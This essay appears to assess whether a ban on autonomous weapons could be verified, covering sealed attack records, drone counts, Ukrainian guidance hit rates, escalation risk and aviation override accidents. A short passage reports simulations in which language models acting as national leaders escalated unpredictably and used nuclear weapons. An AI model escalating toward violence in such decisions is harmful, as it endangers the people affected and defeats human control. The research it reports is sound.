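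Coe and Vaynman assume that *q* is small, as it would be for a missile programme that takes years. Software could push *q* towards 1. If *q* reached 1, *t* would drop out of the formula, because the state would have the weapon before anyone could catch it.

Letting inspectors in raises *t*, but it may also help the rival win a war. If the inspectors learn too much, the rival gains more by attacking than by keeping its side of the bargain. An agreement therefore needs a level of openness that exposes cheating without endangering the state under inspection, and sometimes no such level exists.

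Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, though the great powers did limit the building of large warships, which spies could count. Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, and a government that simply wants a weapon can also use fear of espionage as an excuse. But that motive would not explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had so little left to hide.

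They expect the conflict between inspection and secrecy to be worst for weapons that are small, quick to produce, similar to civilian goods and kept alongside other military secrets. Many drones have all four traits. Their software is also a secret, because an enemy who knew which shapes and heat patterns a drone looks for could build decoys to match.

### Sealing a record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann would check attacks afterwards instead of inspecting weapons beforehand. Their treaty would require a person to decide on each attack, and an international organisation would verify this in five steps:

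1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who the operator and commander were. The army keeps this record.
2. A sealed device at the station, built to a published design, computes a short code called a hash from the record and stores it with the time. If anyone later changes a single bit of the record, it will no longer match the hash.
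3. The station sends the code to a similar device on the drone, which also logs when the weapon fires. The command must come before the shot.
4. Inspectors collect the codes regularly. Nobody can reconstruct the record from them.
5. Once the record is no longer useful to an enemy, the inspectors ask for it and check it against the code. They choose attacks at random or because something looked suspicious.

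This does much to resolve the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors never see the drone's software and see the record of an attack only once it is out of date. They also would not need to check every attack. If 1% of an army's recorded attacks broke the rule and inspectors could recognise each one, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they could recognise only half, the chance would be 78%.

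An army could defeat the scheme by leaving the recorders off some of its drones, because inspectors can sample only recorded attacks. The army could also have an operator press a button every time the software proposed a target. The record would then show a human command even though nobody had really made a decision. The hash would not expose this, since it proves only that nobody altered the record after the device sealed it.

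Jamming is a bigger problem. Many drones destroy themselves when they hit their target, so Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station just before the attack, which a jammed drone can't do. If an operator chose the target and the link then failed, an army that had obeyed the ban would have the same gap in its records as one that had broken it. Armies want autonomy largely because of jamming, so these gaps would be common in the battles that inspectors most needed to check.

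Altmann thinks the equipment would cost little, because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks. He accepts that researchers still need to study systematically how states might cheat.

### Counting drones, pilots and radios

Inspectors could also rely on what they can see. Altmann suggests that states exchange photographs and sizes of their drones and let outsiders watch exercises, as European states have done with tanks. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, adds two clues from inside the drone. A drone with no means of receiving commands very probably acts alone, and one with no specialised AI chip is very probably not autonomous.

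A country could cheat on the first test by fitting a radio it never meant to use. A rule against AI chips in piloted drones would be harder to evade, but armies would resist it because the same chips let a drone follow a target its operator has already chosen.

Limiting the number of drones would reduce what a state could gain by switching its fleet to autonomous control, though it would not show what any drone can do. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think states could fairly easily verify a promise not to build huge drone fleets, though they worry that armies could convert civilian drones. Inspectors might also compare the number of drones with the number of pilots. An army that could launch 50,000 drones in an hour but had trained only 2,000 pilots would look suspicious, unless the drones were meant to fly to fixed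 coordinates. Small drones are easy to hide in warehouses, so these counts would work better for large aircraft.

### Investigating a suspicious attack

Combat can also reveal cheating. Kallenborn suggests looking for drones that react faster than a person could, or for swarms of hundreds that adapt to events together. Investigators can also recover flight logs, video and components from downed drones. But a sophisticated drone may encrypt its data or destroy itself, and a swarm flying preset routes can look autonomous when it isn't.

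The few real cases suggest that cheating would be hard to detect. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence procurement agency denied that anyone had used it that way. Ukraine had wreckage of Russia's V2U drone to examine, but that didn't settle how autonomous the drone is in practice.

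A treaty could let one state demand an inspection of another. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such "challenge inspections", but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), no member has ever requested one. Governments may be reluctant to risk accusing a rival and finding nothing, or prompting the rival to demand an inspection in return.

### Controlling parts and programming chips

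Export records might reveal a programme before anyone used the weapon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that states monitor the production of robots and their components. It also rates inspections of military factories as highly feasible within two to four years, though it expects politics and secrecy to get in the way.

Controls on components are weak against drones because the parts have many other uses. States want to limit military technology without losing its civilian benefits, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) finds this dilemma in almost all technology. The V2U's computing module was a commercial product, and Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball guns at home. Export controls might slow an armed group or a poor state, but they would do little against a country that makes its own chips.

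Aarne and Petrie propose a chip that could prove how a drone's software is set up, for example that it requires a human in the loop. A stronger version would refuse to run software that broke the rule. They call the idea quite speculative. Engineers would have to turn a phrase like "human in the loop" into something a chip can check, and a state could replace the chip when war broke out. A state could also stop providing proof at any moment, although its rivals would notice.

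*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal from November, describes military systems that check their orders against legal rules before acting and send back records of those checks when they regain contact. If someone changed the software after its legal review, the next check would reveal it. The proposal is meant for a state's own commanders and lawyers, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

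People may be better sources of evidence than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure channels and strong incentives for whistleblowers who know of secret AI projects. The same approach could work for weapons, since a large programme needs many engineers and testers. But exposing a programme this way might take a long time. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for about fifteen years before a defector exposed its scale.

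### How fast a fleet could change over

Altmann writes only that a state could load new software "quickly". If the drones already carried suitable cameras and computers, and a technician needed ten minutes to update each one, a hundred technicians could convert 10,000 drones in about 17 hours. If the drones needed new computers, the work might take weeks or months.

Some armed forces are making software easier to replace for unrelated reasons. In February 2026 the US Air Force publicly validated its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026). The standard is meant to let different companies' software run on the same aircraft.

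Apart from Altmann's figure for sealed records, the times below are rough estimates.

| Method | When it might first reveal a breach |
|---|---|
| Spies and whistleblowers | During development, perhaps years before use, or never |
| Export and component records | When the state buys parts, though they rarely prove anything |
| Counts of drones and pilots | At a routine inspection before use |
| Chips that prove how a drone is set up | At the next check, or when the proof stops |
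| Battlefield clues and wreckage | Days to months after an attack |
| Sealed records | Months to about a year after an attack |

A state with finished software could convert its fleet before most of these methods revealed anything, but developing the software takes much longer. Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which a state would struggle to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they concluded that records, routine inspections and national intelligence together should be enough to deter cheating.

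That argument was more convincing for a total ban than it is for a partial one. If a treaty allowed drones that hunt tanks but banned drones that hunt people, an army could test nearly everything in the open, where satellite images would show only a permitted weapon, and secretly train the software to recognise people.

Secret software brings little military benefit until a state uses it, so the delay that matters most for restraint is the time between the first illegal attack and the rival's response. A year would be far too long in a war like Ukraine's, but it might be short enough for rivals who clash occasionally and expect to keep dealing with each other. The victim could also convert its own fleet within days if it had software ready. Aarne and Petrie think verification could be stable on these terms, provided both sides want it and each can respond in kind. But both sides would then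 be one software update away from having the banned weapon, and in a crisis each would be tempted to switch first.

### Treaties that do without inspectors

Supporters of a ban can reply that many arms treaties have no inspectors. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026), Wan, Tefera and colleagues found that nearly 40% of 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 had no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, though neither ban has compliance measures.

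The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke, has no inspectors either. These cases suggest that a ban can do without inspectors if states don't much want the weapon, or if they can tolerate a rival's cheating, as the United States could with Soviet germ weapons. It is unclear whether drones that hunt people meet either condition, so the laser ban's good record is only mildly encouraging.

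Altmann says governments have sometimes used the difficulty of verification as a pretext to avoid arguing openly against arms control, and he considers political will the main obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the technical problems matter. The talks in Geneva support this view. The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) relied on states to review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents. In September 2026 the chair also dropped a paragraph that, according to Austria's delegate in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), covered manufacturing.

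### A trial inspection

Governments could test the technical claims without waiting for a treaty. Altmann suggests modelling the tests on earlier joint trials of nuclear verification. In one, Britain and Norway rehearsed inspecting the dismantling of a warhead, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state.

A trial for drones would need an army unit with a few hundred of them, fitted with Gubrud and Altmann's recorders. The unit would fly mock attacks under heavy jamming, and some of its drones would destroy themselves. Its commander would switch part of the fleet to autonomous attack and try to hide this. Inspectors would use the records, the wreckage and what observers saw to judge which attacks a person had decided on. A separate team would study everything the inspectors received and look for ways to defeat the drones.

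The organisers should measure how long the switch took, how many illegal attacks the inspectors caught and how soon, how often they wrongly accused the unit, and how much the separate team learned. They should run the trial once with drones that carry AI chips and once with drones that don't, to find out whether banning the chips would be worth the military disadvantage. If inspectors caught most of the cheating within weeks and the separate team learned little, opponents would struggle to keep calling a ban unverifiable. If the unit converted its drones overnight and its records still passed inspection, supporters would have to argue that a ban is worth having even when rivals can cheat.

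## What a state gives up by abstaining and risks by joining in

A government that can't be sure of catching a rival's cheating in time needs to know how much of an advantage the rival would gain. The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence, because both armies fly millions of drones under constant jamming and have strong reasons to automate them. So far, software has mostly steered drones over the last stretch to a target that a person chose. This has probably made the drones much more effective, but most proposed bans would still allow it.

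### How the guidance works

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, describes a widely used Ukrainian system called VGI-9. A pilot flies the drone towards the front by video. If jamming weakens the signal, the pilot can set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it is through the jamming. The pilot then finds and confirms a target and switches on the target lock, after which the software steers the drone even if the pilot loses contact.

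Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. In combat, Ukrainian software recognises targets from about a kilometre away on average, so the pilot can choose a target before the drone comes within the jammer's range. Pavlov and Hunder, reporting for Reuters in November 2025, quoted a pilot who said he could not have hit what looked like a tank 20 kilometres away without the software's help.

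Such drones were rare at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the army wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that the guidance became common on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026, when the longer-range drones began hitting Russian supply convoys far behind the front.

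Russia has similar equipment. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in by itself after its operator picks the target.

### Hit rates with and without it

Several Ukrainian units and companies told CSIS that machine guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but the midpoints of the ranges differ by a factor of five. Most of the people who supplied the figures make the systems or want more of them, and they gave no flight records as evidence.

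The size of the gain also depends on the pilot. CSIS heard that highly skilled pilots hit 30–50% of the time without the software. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer on a Ukrainian drone team, wrote in War on the Rocks that by his own count 43% of sorties hit the intended target, or 20–30% if he included missions the team had to turn down because of weather, faults or jamming. Compared with skilled pilots flying without it, the software may increase hits by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.5.

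Pilots can also avoid jamming by flying a drone on a fibre-optic cable, as Russia first did on a large scale in Kursk in August 2024, according to the Atlantic Council. But the founder of VYRIY, a Ukrainian manufacturer, said in Militarnyi's *Vyriy Founder Compares Accuracy of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones* that only 10–30% of these drones reach targets up to 15 kilometres away, and up to 50% reach their targets with a 10-kilometre spool. UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?* adds that they are slower and vulnerable to bad weather and cable damage.

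| Type of control | Share that hit or reach the target | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Radio, typical pilot | 10–20% | Army units and makers, through CSIS |
| Radio, highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | Drone operators, through CSIS |
| One team's sorties, 2024–25 | 43% | A team member's count, in War on the Rocks |
| Fibre-optic cable, up to 15 km | 10–30% | A maker, through Militarnyi |
| Person chooses, software finishes | 70–80% | Army units and makers, through CSIS |
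| Software chooses and finishes | No published figure | |

If drones that nobody can jam still miss this often, jamming can't be the only cause of misses. Some of the software's advantage probably comes from flying better than a tired pilot with a poor video feed. The comparison is rough, though, because armies may save cable drones for places where radio drones fail.

A Ukrainian government trial gives slightly firmer evidence. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of seven companies succeeded at least twice in three attempts, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. But a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing such a test, and the ministry doesn't mention any jamming.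 It also reports that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, but doesn't give the starting number.

### How often a machine has chosen the target

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. People had programmed it to fly to the station, but it chose its exact target there itself, most likely propane tanks, according to the Ukrainian officers and experts cited in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Bondar said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a targeting system killing civilians.

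The investigators found a small Nvidia computer on board and no antenna. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone, but not that it chose its own target, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The software is better evidence. The Russians had not encrypted it, and Ukrainian officials said it showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. Reporters saw the computers in two other drones but had to rely on the officials' account of the code.

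This is stronger evidence than anyone has published about the V2U, Russia's other reportedly autonomous drone, but it doesn't show how common such attacks are. Ukraine told reporters that Russia had been testing the Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the deaths, Костенко (2026) reported a claim by the radio expert known as Flash that Russia was using them there on a mass scale, in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*. Ukraine is testing its own self-targeting systems in Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

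In April, more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* thought nobody had a fully autonomous weapon. The July attack suggests Russia has one, at least for simple jobs. It is less clear that these weapons work well. A Ukrainian officer said that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that pilots could see, and the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall. In September, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) still reported that the technology could not fully replace an operator.

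A narrow ban on targeting people might not cover the Molniya, which killed people while apparently looking for tanks of gas. The Red Cross's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature would cover it. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilian objects, whether a person or a program aims the drone.

### The part of the advantage a ban would remove

Most of what drones have done in Ukraine would be possible under a ban on autonomous weapons, though people who say a country can't safely give up these weapons often point to the drones' record there.

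Much of the military effect of drones comes from having huge numbers of cheap ones. The Institute for the Study of War estimates that in 2025 Russia made about two million small drones that pilots fly by video, and Ukraine closer to three million. The institute's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* cites a serviceman's account that on one road near Pokrovsk that summer, Russian drones hit two or three Ukrainian vehicles a day and forced soldiers to carry supplies on foot. Drones had these effects before either army is known to have let software choose targets on any scale.

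Machine guidance lets an army hit more targets with the same number of drones. CSIS reports that one or two guided drones can do a job that used to take eight or nine. One Ukrainian company's guidance module costs $50 to $100, far less than the extra drones it saves, which are worth several hundred dollars each.

Removing human approval helps when the pilot loses contact before finding a target. Let *r* be the share of flights in which this happens, and *h* the chance that the drone then finds and hits a worthwhile target on its own. If a pilot who finds a target hits it 75% of the time with machine guidance, 100 drones make 75(1 − *r*) hits. Letting the software choose a target when the pilot can't adds 100*rh* hits.

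With *r* at 0.2 and *h* at 0.4, guided drones score 60 hits, and removing human approval adds 8. With *r* at 0.6, they score 30, and removing approval adds 24, which could matter a great deal in a close battle. These values are invented because neither army has published real ones, but they show how an army could gain a lot from machine guidance and only a little from removing the human decision. They also show why that might change if jamming got worse.

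Removing human approval could also save labour, but most of the work is flying the drone. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. If software also handles take-off and navigation, one person could approve attacks by several drones, provided the drones stay in contact. Without contact, the army must either give up the attack or let the machine decide.

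A state would give up less by banning only drones that hunt people than by banning all autonomous weapons. The narrower ban would weaken it most in a war like Ukraine's, where infantry often move in small groups on foot.

### Defence without the same weapon

A state can shoot down drones that hunt people without having any of its own, though such drones are harder to defend against. The Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia sent out no radio signals, so equipment that detects a drone's transmissions would not have found them. They had no control link to jam, and they navigated using terrain images they carried. A defender therefore needs radar, cameras or microphones to find such drones, and guns, nets or interceptors to stop them.

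Ukraine is automating that defence. Fedorov said that a new interceptor system automated 95% of the work of destroying a Shahed drone, though the operator still selects the target and authorises the attack, according to Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions*. That figure is a minister's claim about a system he was promoting, but the example shows that even fast defences can sometimes wait for a person's approval. Where they can't, most proposals would allow them to fire automatically at drones and missiles.

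Cheap physical measures also help against autonomous weapons. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, Russia put tyres and different coats of paint on its aircraft to confuse image-recognition software. Such tricks might fool a human pilot less easily than a program that wasn't trained on them.

But relying on defence alone is risky. In a *RUSI Journal* study of Ukraine's long-range drone attacks, Plichta criticises earlier scholars for assuming that drones are easy to shoot down. Defenders also reduce attacks by killing drone pilots, and they have fewer people to target if the enemy's drones need no pilots. A state without autonomous attack drones would need another way to hit launch sites and factories, but missiles and piloted drones will often do, since these are mostly fixed targets that officers can choose in advance.

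It would also need a few autonomous attackers of its own for testing defences, but not a fleet.

A country with good air defences and plenty of long-range weapons probably loses little by giving up drones that hunt people. A poorer country facing a larger army has more reason to worry about doing so.

### Escalation faster than leaders can act

The most serious danger of joining in is an accidental war. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine two fleets of autonomous weapons monitoring each other at close range during a crisis. One side's software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a missile launch and fire. The other side's software would fire back, and both fleets might be fighting before either government knew why.

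In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported it as a malfunction. If two fleets of autonomous weapons had to react within seconds, no officer would have time to make that judgment.

Altmann and Sauer compare the danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices plunged, then mostly recovered, within about half an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt two hostile armies.

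Testing is unlikely to remove the risk of mistaken fire, because neither side will lend the other its software to practise against. If two fleets come close to each other 1,000 times a day and one encounter in 100,000 leads to mistaken fire, the chance of at least one such incident in a 30-day crisis is about 26%. Testers would need about 300,000 encounters without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the error rate was no higher than one in 100,000.

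One exchange of fire need not lead to war, however. Drones run out of fuel and ammunition, and leaders could order the rest home if they could still contact them. Governments have also gone through deadly clashes between human crews without escalating. The danger is greatest if a government might lose something vital in the first minutes, such as its air defences or the radars that warn of a nuclear attack.

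In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, argued that leaders have a reason to strike first if they expect to lose quickly in a war fought at machine speed. Rivals also can't easily judge each other's strength, because much of a weapon's ability is in its software, and they may fear the worst. But he pointed out that armies have a selfish reason not to field unreliable weapons, because commanders want weapons they can control. That should reduce the danger in peacetime, though less so for an army that is losing.

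### What happened in wargames

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame in which the research organisation RAND tested some of these ideas. Players represented countries in a future East Asian crisis involving the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas, in a world where AI and autonomous systems were common. They commanded crewed and uncrewed forces and could change how much autonomy their machines had.

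Some players gave their machines more autonomy to show resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert. The machines then responded to unexpected events with force that the people in charge would have preferred not to use. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an enemy wants to de-escalate.

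This was one game with imaginary weapons, and its designers had to decide how the machines would behave, so we can't use it to estimate how likely accidental escalation is. The players' use of autonomy as a signal is more informative because they came up with it themselves. If real governments did the same, they would loosen control over their weapons at the most dangerous point in a crisis.

More recent studies have AI models make the decisions of national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, each running simulated worlds of eight countries. All five showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between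 the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and were sensitive to changes in the scenario.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model ever surrendered. The crises were recognizably games with no real lives at stake, and their nuclear setting made nuclear moves more likely. The results are a good reason not to let such models make decisions about war, but they have little bearing on drones, because the software that follows a lorry through a camera doesn't assess threats or plan a campaign.

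### Why machines might calm a crisis

Defensive machines could make leaders more patient. A government that expects to stop most of an attack has less need to strike first or to avenge heavy losses. Many Israelis credited Iron Dome, a highly automated rocket defence, with helping their government avoid a ground invasion of Gaza in November 2012. But Israel invaded in 2014, with more Iron Dome batteries than before, so good defences can give leaders more time to decide but don't guarantee restraint.

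Losing a machine also creates less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Donald Trump called off air strikes he had been told might kill 150 people. He said that killing so many would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. *Wargame of Drones* (2022), by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, reports similar behaviour in experimental games, in which players who lost a drone retaliated less than those who lost a crewed aircraft.

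Having no crew aboard is a real advantage, but it doesn't depend on letting a machine choose targets, since remotely piloted drones have no crew aboard either. The American drone over Iran carried no weapons. Governments may also send machines on missions they consider too dangerous for people, and rivals may be more willing to shoot at them. More clashes could cancel some of the benefit of milder responses. The worst case would be machines deciding when to fire on crewed ships and aircraft.

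### What armed groups could copy

Armed groups already use drones. Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters in Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and Hamas used drones against Israeli border posts on 7 October 2023. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* cites other recent cases, including an attack on an American base in Iraq with a small piloted drone.

The parts for an autonomous version are easy to get. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that the Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs a few hundred dollars and that Russia could get it through resellers, even though Nvidia doesn't sell there. CSIS describes a Ukrainian guidance kit that uses a free autopilot program. Its makers trained it on open-source data, and it can recognise infantry and civilian cars as well as tanks.

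Making all this work together is harder. The head of one company that supplies Ukraine told Euromaidan Press that matching terrain images was only one of some 36 things that had to work well. But an armed group that doesn't mind killing bystanders can accept mistakes that a careful army would not. It may only need a drone that reaches a crowd and attacks anyone there.

If one country abstained, others could still buy the computers and download free software, but they would have fewer finished weapons to steal, buy or recover from a battlefield. Some of the drones in Zaporizhzhia, for example, landed almost intact, and Ukraine could read their code. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software for this reason, which should slow copying, but an army that fields thousands of drones has to expect that others will get hold of some.

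### Measuring the advantage

An army could measure how much it gains by removing human approval by flying four versions of the same drone: one piloted by radio, one piloted through a cable, one whose software locks onto a target a person chose, and one whose software chooses the target. It should assign missions to the versions at random, so that the best crews don't all get the newest equipment, and test every version against the same jamming and decoys. It should count every launch, including those that never reach the target area, and every attack on the wrong object.

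Such a trial would usually need only about 55 flights of each version to tell a 50% hit rate from a 75% one. Telling 70% from 75% would take about 1,250 of each, but a difference that small would hardly justify the risks of removing the person.

Trials can't show how often pilots in a real war lose contact before they find a target. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have much of that information in their flight records but little reason to publish it. Arms Control Wonk's *On 'FIRMS' Ground* instead used satellite data to estimate how far strikes fell from the front line, and found that the median distance rose from 12.3 kilometres in 2024 to 19 in 2025, but such data don't show who chose the targets. Ukraine could give allied governments a sample of its records in confidence, with enough detail to work out how often its pilots lost a target they would otherwise have attacked.

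## Whether the aviation record carries over to weapons

Software that overrides pilots has also caused accidents. The investigators' reports help explain why some of these systems save lives while others cause deaths, and help show whether a weapon could resemble the life-saving ones.

### When the software was wrong

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and the new engines tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the tail. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle, although the aircraft had two.

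On 29 October 2018 a badly calibrated sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS began pushing the nose down soon after take-off. The captain raised it with a switch on his control column, but MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later, and this happened more than twenty times. He then handed control to his first officer, who corrected less each time, and the jet dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

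Five months later a similar malfunction brought down a 737 MAX in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The crew cut power to the tail's motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the jet was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. When they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

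Pilots could switch MCAS off, but first they had to work out what was happening. Boeing had assumed that they would do so within seconds, and had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. AVweb's *Lion Air* lists Boeing's wrong assumptions and inadequate documentation alongside poor maintenance, lapses in training and the many alerts the crew faced at once. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they used the cut-off switches and landed safely.

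Albright (2019), in *Case Study Lion Air 610*, worries that the argument over blame will obscure the need for better pilot training. Better training might have saved both aircraft. But a safety system is badly designed if it can kill everyone on board when one sensor fails and the crew is slow to understand why. Boeing has since changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to push the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

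Comparing sensors doesn't always prevent such failures. On 7 October 2008 Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending occasional false values. If one unit's value for the wings' angle disagreed with the other two, the flight computers were supposed to use a stored value for 1.2 seconds. *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011), the Australian investigators' report, explains that this didn't work when false values arrived 1.2 seconds apart. The computers responded as if the wings were at a dangerously steep angle, and pushed the nose down.

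The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously. Airbus's designers had reviewed, simulated and tested the system in the early 1990s without finding the flaw. The flaw caused a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours, and Airbus then redesigned the software.

### When the human was wrong

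In the Überlingen collision of 2002, the machine gave good advice and the person with authority had poor information. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators, BFU, records that the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, told them to climb. The copilot pointed this out, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

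The controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Because of maintenance that night, he had no visual collision alert and his main phone lines were off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call him eleven times. He told the Tupolev's crew that the DHL jet was to their right when it was to their left, and he missed the DHL crew's report that they were descending on TCAS's instructions.

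Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet, and they collided at 34,890 because the Tupolev crew followed the controller's order to descend while the other crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend. If either aircraft had stayed level, the other would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. So the crews would probably have survived if both had obeyed TCAS, or if both had ignored it and the Tupolev had descended as the controller ordered.

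The rules in force were partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. But TCAS was coordinating both aircraft, while the controller didn't know what the DHL crew were doing. The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS over the controller unless doing so is too dangerous, and authorities later made that rule explicit.

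*Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes a warning that came before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. Giving the human priority over TCAS contributed to the 71 deaths at Überlingen, even though it sounds like the cautious choice.

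### What safe overrides have in common

These accidents and the successes of systems such as Auto GCAS, which pulls F-16s away from the ground, suggest five conditions under which a machine can safely override a person:

- **The people affected share its goal.** Pilots and passengers don't want to hit a mountain or another aircraft.
- **Its sensors are reliable.** Auto GCAS does nothing if it can't confirm which way up the jet is, whereas the original MCAS trusted one sensor.
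- **It does one narrow thing, briefly.** Auto GCAS makes a single manoeuvre and returns control. MCAS kept pushing.
- **Engineers have tested it extensively,** and they correct the faults that appear later.
- **A person can usually cancel it,** and knows how. Airbus's hard limits are a partial exception.

The conditions come from a handful of systems, and Qantas Flight 72 shows that meeting most of them doesn't guarantee safety. But we can use them to judge whether a weapon is similar enough to Auto GCAS for Auto GCAS's record to count in the weapon's favor.

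### Why most weapons fail these conditions

An F-16's software does what its pilot would do if he weren't unconscious or disoriented, but a weapon does something its target doesn't want. F-16 pilots also accept some risk of a malfunction in exchange for protection, while a farmer whom a drone might mistake for a soldier bears the risk and gets nothing in return.

Unlike mountains, enemies try to fool radar. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), Galliott and Scholz, who support military AI, describe an experiment in which researchers added marks resembling wear to a stop sign. An image-recognition program then identified it as a 45-mph speed sign every time. Other researchers found that such signs did not fool a program that first had to find the sign in a scene. Galliott and Scholz are right that a trick that works in the laboratory may fail outdoors, where distance, angle and light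 vary. But an enemy with a captured drone can keep testing tricks on it until one works.

Weapons are also harder to test. In thirty days of war in Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. Even nine successes out of nine would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Armies can simulate thousands more attacks, but their engineers have to guess what an enemy will do.

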